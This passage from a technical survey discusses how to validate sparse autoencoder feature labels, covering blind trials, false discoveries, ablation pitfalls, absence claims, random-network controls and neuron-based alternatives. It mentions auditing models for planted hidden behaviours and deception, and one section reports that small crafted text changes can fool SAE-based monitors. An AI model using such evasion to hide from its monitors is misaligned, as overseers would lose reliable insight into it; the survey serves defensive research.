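| Predict an intervention | Steering at several strengths on new prompts, against random directions of matched size | The predicted change does not appear, or the controls produce it too |
| Name a cause | Changing the suspected cause in the prompt and ablating the feature, with rival explanations tested alongside | The response stays the same, or a rival explanation predicts the results better |
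| Show that something is absent | Finding planted examples as rare and faint as the thing in question | The method misses the planted examples |

A label can fail one test and still pass a later one. The reputation feature in Gemma 2 9B had a detection score of only 0.6, yet its effect on the output was easy to describe. But passing an early test is never a substitute for passing a later one, and papers often fail to distinguish the two. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a 2026 study of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, found that readers could interpret about half of the claims as stronger than the evidence supports. It attributes this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

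### Trials with and without labels

When labels only suggest where to look, individual labels can be wrong as long as the whole set helps investigators find more than they would have found without it. A fair trial gives two groups of investigators the same targets, time and computing budget, but gives labels to only one group. The other group can use the time and computing that the first group spends on labels to have more conversations with the model. A third group could get the same list with the labels shuffled among the features, which takes just as long to read. If the third group does as well as the group with unshuffled labels, the content of the labels isn't helping.

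These trials need more runs than people might expect. Suppose investigators with labels find a planted behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, as happened with one AuditBench model. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed success rate and $n$ is the number of runs, a standard 95% interval for the true rate (the Wilson interval, with $z = 1.96$) is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

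This gives a range of about 28% to 72% for 8 successes in 16 runs, and about 1% to 28% for 1 success in 16, the result without labels on the same model. Even if someone had chosen this model in advance, the size of the gain would be uncertain. Narrowing the first interval to ten points on either side would take about 92 runs. Each group would need about 370 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the true rate from 35% to 45%.

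More runs on one model improve the estimate for that model only. Researchers need to test more kinds of fault to learn whether labels help with unfamiliar ones.

### Screening 65,536 features

Suppose a researcher compares honest and deceptive answers across 65,536 features and keeps every feature whose difference would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Even if no feature is related to deception, about 655 features (1% of 65,536) will pass.

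The labels of these 655 features can make the result look convincing. If one label in 200 mentions lying, secrecy or fraud, about three of these chance hits will have such a label. A relevant label near the top of the list is therefore weak confirmation.

Suppose that 100 features are connected with deception and the test catches 90 of them. The list also contains about 654 chance hits, which make up 88% of its 744 entries. If the researcher repeats the test on new answers with the same threshold and power, about 81 of the real features and 7 of the chance hits will pass. Confirming the features requires new data because all 744 would pass again on the original answers.

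Separate data do not help if both sets have the same flaw, such as the question marks that appeared only in the harmless prompts of Google DeepMind's first dataset.

Some methods limit false discoveries at the first stage. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compares features with artificial copies, called knockoffs, that imitate how the features vary together but have no connection with the outcome. From 512 highly active features in Pythia 70M, the method selected 129 as relevant to classifying sentiment, with a target of at most 10% false selections on average, or about 13 of the 129. The guarantee assumes that the features' joint distribution is modeled correctly. The method uses a Gaussian, which is probably a rough fit for features that are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the 512 features carry no signal for the task, but some of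 those may carry a signal too weak for the test to detect.

### Identifying a concept

To test whether a label identifies a concept, researchers need passages that they did not use to train the SAE or generate the label. Some should resemble examples of the concept without being examples of it. Others should activate the feature only weakly, because a broad feature can look narrow when researchers examine only its strongest activations.

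What counts as a near miss depends on the label. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature for a grammatical pattern should keep firing when the words change but the grammar doesn't, while a feature for a particular word doesn't have to. If the label is "past tense", replacing "walked" with "jumped" should leave the feature active, and replacing it with "walks" should switch it off. They also recommend checking whether the same label fits unrelated features. A label like "formal text" could pass a test against random passages and still fit hundreds of features.

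One can test a label's sensitivity by writing new texts from the label and checking whether the feature activates on them. If it doesn't activate on many of them, the label may be too broad or the feature may be unreliable. Tian and colleagues had a second writer imitate activating passages without seeing the label, which helps to distinguish between these two explanations.

Harder tests also make it easier to tell good features from bad ones. *SAE-Audit* (2026) uses SAE features to help predict the results of clinical trials. It had one language model name each feature and another use only that name to pick out the passages that activate the feature. In the task of predicting whether a trial would be completed, 46% of SAE features passed the standard test, compared with 25% of neurons and 20% of random directions. On a harder version of the test, 25% of SAE features passed, compared with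 7% of neurons and 4% of random directions. SAE features passed the standard test about twice as often as random directions and the harder one about six times as often, but three-quarters of them failed the harder test.

### Predicting an intervention

A label that passes these tests may still give a poor prediction of what happens when someone changes the feature. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how often the two agree in four SAEs for two small Pythia models. It used 60% of the text to train the SAEs, 20% to match each feature with the next token most over-represented where the feature fires, and the last 20% to test ablation. For a feature matched with concept $C$, the test statistic is

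$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}\left[\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}\right]}$$

Here $\Delta L_C$ is how much ablation worsens the model's predictions where the concept occurs, $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ is how much it worsens them elsewhere, and SE is the standard error. Ablation supports the match if $S$ is above 1.96 and predictions of the concept get worse.

Ablation had the expected effect for 45% of the 405 features with strong matches, compared with 0.5% of control features that had similar firing rates and strengths but different matches. What a feature fires on therefore helps predict its effect, but in this test more than half of the strong matches did not lead to the expected effect. Ordinary labels might do worse, because the concepts tested here were next tokens, which are closer to the output than most descriptions of a passage.

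A test can also fail to detect real effects. To check for this, the researchers used gradients to choose directions that should affect the token in question, then ablated them. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions but supported only 40% of the features, so low sensitivity explains little of the features' failure rate. In the larger model, ablating the chosen directions often had the wrong relative effect, so a feature's failure there is hard to interpret. The researchers also tried turning features up where they were normally inactive. This second test supported 65% of the features, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. Someone who plans to turn a feature up should use the second test.

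Random directions of the same length help rule out the possibility that any push of that size would have the same effect, and features with similar activity, like those in this experiment, help rule out that any active feature would. Testing several strengths, as in the steering grid, avoids rejecting a good label because the first strength was too weak or too strong.

A method that uses feature labels should be compared with a strong alternative that doesn't. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss CLaS-Bench, which tests methods for making Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer in a chosen language. A vector made by subtracting average activations scored 84.5, while the same procedure with SAE features scored 42.3. Each method used its own selected layer, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. Still, someone who only wants the model to answer in French has little reason to search for a labelled feature.

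### Naming a cause

Even a convincing ablation can point to a cause that the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues that works roughly as follows. Take an activation with two entries. The first is 1 when the text mentions France and 0 otherwise, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. Now suppose an SAE has a feature that fires on France, with decoder direction $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and strength $x \cdot d$. Ablating it on a text about France gives

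$$x' = (1, 0) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The change in the second entry changes the output, and only on texts about France. The feature therefore seems to pass every test, even though the unmodified model never used this route. The ablation itself carried the signal from the first entry to the second. Changing each entry separately would reveal this. Removing the first would have no effect, and the second never varies in ordinary text.

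Ablation can also miss a feature that the model normally uses. If the model passes the same information along two routes, ablating a feature on one of them may change nothing.

An investigator needs more than one kind of evidence to name the cause of a response. The investigator should change the suspected cause in the prompt, as CHIVE does, and ablate the feature while the model writes that response. To rule out a rival explanation, the investigator needs an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. If editing the prompt changes the response but ablating the feature does not, the investigator has probably found the right part of the prompt but has not shown that it affects the response through the feature.

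The conclusion should also hold under reasonable changes to the analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that an audit is worth commissioning only if two auditors would reach the same conclusion. It found that evidence about circuits (the connected parts of a model that researchers identify as producing a behaviour) changed across defensible choices of method. Repeating an analysis with a different SAE or set of prompts would test feature labels in the same way. This stability matters most when someone wants to submit the result to a regulator. EU law, for example, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their systems' general logic.

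### Why silence is weak evidence

The hardest use of a label is to conclude that something is absent because the relevant feature did not fire. Suppose the chance that a text contains a concept is $\pi$, and the feature fires on a share $s$ of texts that contain it and on no others. If the feature is silent, the chance that the concept is present is

$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)}$$

With $\pi = 10\%$ and $s = 50\%$, the chance falls only from 10% to 5.3% when the feature does not fire. Not firing on many texts would be much stronger evidence if the feature missed texts independently, but the usual causes of a miss tend to affect many texts at once.

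The SAE may not capture the relevant part of the activation. Wu and Che's atlas left 31–53% of the variance unexplained in its reference models. It left 59% unexplained in Mistral and 73% in Qwen when those models were not included in the atlas. An SAE can also explain most of the variance but miss most of the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, and almost all the features they recovered were common. The fourth type recovered 43%. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in a real model, but the bias towards common features is worrying for audits because hidden behaviour is often rare.

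The SAE may also have no feature for the concept. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training the same SAE twice on the same data can produce different concepts, so a missing feature may be an accident of one training run. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that when compute is limited, an SAE's reconstruction of activations can appear to have converged even though its directions match those of another run almost no better than random directions would. Peng and colleagues found much better agreement in SAEs for text embeddings, so the severity of the problem varies.

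Finally, the feature may exist but not fire. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives rules that the best possible dictionary must follow, including that no feature fires only when another does. An algebra feature would break this rule if a general mathematics feature always fired alongside it. This helps explain absorption, in which the mathematics feature doesn't fire on algebra. In that case, we can't tell from the mathematics feature whether the model represents the passage as mathematics. Dorrell also found that real SAEs follow these rules on data like their training data but increasingly break them on more distant data. A feature's failure to fire may therefore be least informative in unusual test scenarios.

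A linear probe on the original activations avoids the SAE's gaps, but a low probe score doesn't prove that the information is absent. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a model stores two rare features in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each feature is 0 or 1. No linear formula can recover more than half the variance of either feature from $h$. Keeping only the positive part of $h$ recovers $f_1$ except when both features are present. If each feature occurs 1% of the time, this recovers about 99% of the variance of $f_1$. The example shows that a linear method can recover a feature's exact value poorly even when the information is present, although a linear classifier with a threshold would detect $f_1$ well here.

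An auditor who claims that a behaviour is absent needs evidence that the method can detect it. The auditor could plant examples of the same kind of behaviour, as rare and subtle as the suspected one, and count how many the method detects. If it detects all of 60 planted examples, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. If the method then finds nothing in the texts examined, the auditor could conclude that behaviour like the planted examples is probably absent from those texts, but not that the model has no hidden behaviour.

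### Random networks and random dictionaries

Good label scores may reflect the text or the scoring method more than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers with the same mean and variance, then trained and labelled SAEs on them as usual. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In a further control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

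A network with random weights still turns the same token into related activations each time, so an SAE can find features that fire on particular words. Commenters in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the results, argue that such features are the easiest to label, which would explain the high scores. They also point out that Bricken and colleagues tried random weights in 2023. Bricken's team found many features for single words such as "span" in a random one-layer model, but could make little sense of the rest.

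Heap and colleagues' data support this explanation. They measured how widely each feature's activation spread across tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the randomised models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also found that features from two SAEs for the real Pythia 70M were more alike than features from the real model and a randomised version of it.

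A label such as "the word 'span'" may therefore be perfectly accurate even in a random network, so its high score does not show that the model has learned anything. These results have little bearing on labels that only identify what is in a text, but they seriously weaken the case for using label scores as evidence about how a model works.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the real model and randomises parts of the SAE instead. Its main result is that these SAEs get nearly the same label scores as fully trained ones. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the version that came closest to ordinary SAEs could still learn a great deal. Its directions started out random but could move during training, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with a new target perpendicular to its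 starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In Gemma 2 2B, where activations have 2,304 entries, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

Stricter versions usually did worse. SAEs with completely fixed directions or firing patterns explained about 0.6 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for a fully trained SAE. With fixed firing patterns, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. On a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language people speak there, SAEs with fixed directions scored 0.57–0.62 and trained SAEs about 0.72–0.74. But SAEs with fixed directions sometimes matched trained ones at classifying text from a single feature, probably because a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will contain some useful ones by chance. The researchers say they are criticizing how people evaluate SAEs, not rejecting SAEs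 themselves.

*SAE-Audit* also shows that task accuracy is a poor test of whether features have meaningful labels. Its SAE features matched 58 expert-annotated clinical attributes, while random directions matched 19. Yet a classifier using random directions came close enough in accuracy that the paper describes the SAE version only as "at least as accurate".

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, proposes making such controls routine. Researchers would apply the same method to many randomised models and count how often the results are as good as the real model's. With 19 randomised copies, for example, the probability that the real model beats them all by chance is at most 5%.

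### Small changes to the input

Even an accurate label may become unreliable when someone tries to fool the SAE. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. In most of their scenarios, tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a text could alter which concepts an SAE appeared to detect while barely affecting the model's own activations. They conclude that SAE features may be unsuitable for monitoring models without further processing.

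The researchers searched for changes that would have this effect, so ordinary typing errors may be much less disruptive. How much this matters depends on who controls the text. A historian studying old speeches can check whether a feature responds consistently to paraphrases. A company that uses features to watch for misuse must assume some users will try to avoid detection, so it needs testers who try to do the same. An attacker might also trigger a feature falsely, which makes both its activity and its inactivity less reliable as evidence.

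### Better tests or better units

The tests described above treat a label as a hypothesis. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that researchers can reliably correct a claim about a model only if some result could prove it wrong. A vague label such as "abstract reasoning" does not meet this standard until someone specifies which texts should and should not activate the feature.

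Another view is that the need for so much testing suggests SAE features are the wrong units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers should study a network's own neurons instead. Cammarata started OpenAI's 2023 project on labelling neurons, which found only about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. He now estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3 32B (apparently a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained.

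He thinks researchers misread neurons that seemed to do several unrelated things. He says a neuron often starts by detecting one pattern and then adds related ones. One neuron began by detecting "iy" and later also detected "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He also re-examines a famous image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He and other researchers had taken this as evidence of superposition, but he now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

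If he is right, some of the problems with SAEs would disappear. A neuron is part of the model, so it has no reconstruction error and does not depend on a separate dictionary that might come out differently if retrained. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds some support. It reports that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with the neurons in its MLP layers as with SAE features.

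The evidence so far does not settle this question. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and his percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on how he treats weak activations and what he counts as one job. In *SAE-Audit*, neurons matched only 5 of the experts' attributes, while SAE features matched 58. But that comparison covers only one specialised field, and Cammarata argues that weak tools have made neurons look less interpretable than they are. Running his audit on a randomised copy of Qwen would show how much of the 90% reflects what the model has learned.

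Direct descriptions, such as those an NLA produces, do not rely on a fixed list of units. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) argues that they face the same problem as SAE labels, because an accurate description of what an activation contains does not show that the model uses it. It treats both as candidates that need causal tests before anyone reports them as findings. Neurons with a single clear function, such as OpenAI's full-stop neuron, need the same tests.

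Better units could still reduce the resources the tests need and make them more likely to succeed. Blind trials could measure this by giving groups of investigators equal resources, with one group getting SAE labels, another neuron labels, another free-text descriptions and another no access to activations. AuditBench already has suitable models, and the groups' success at finding the hidden behaviour in them would measure each approach better than how easily people can describe its units.
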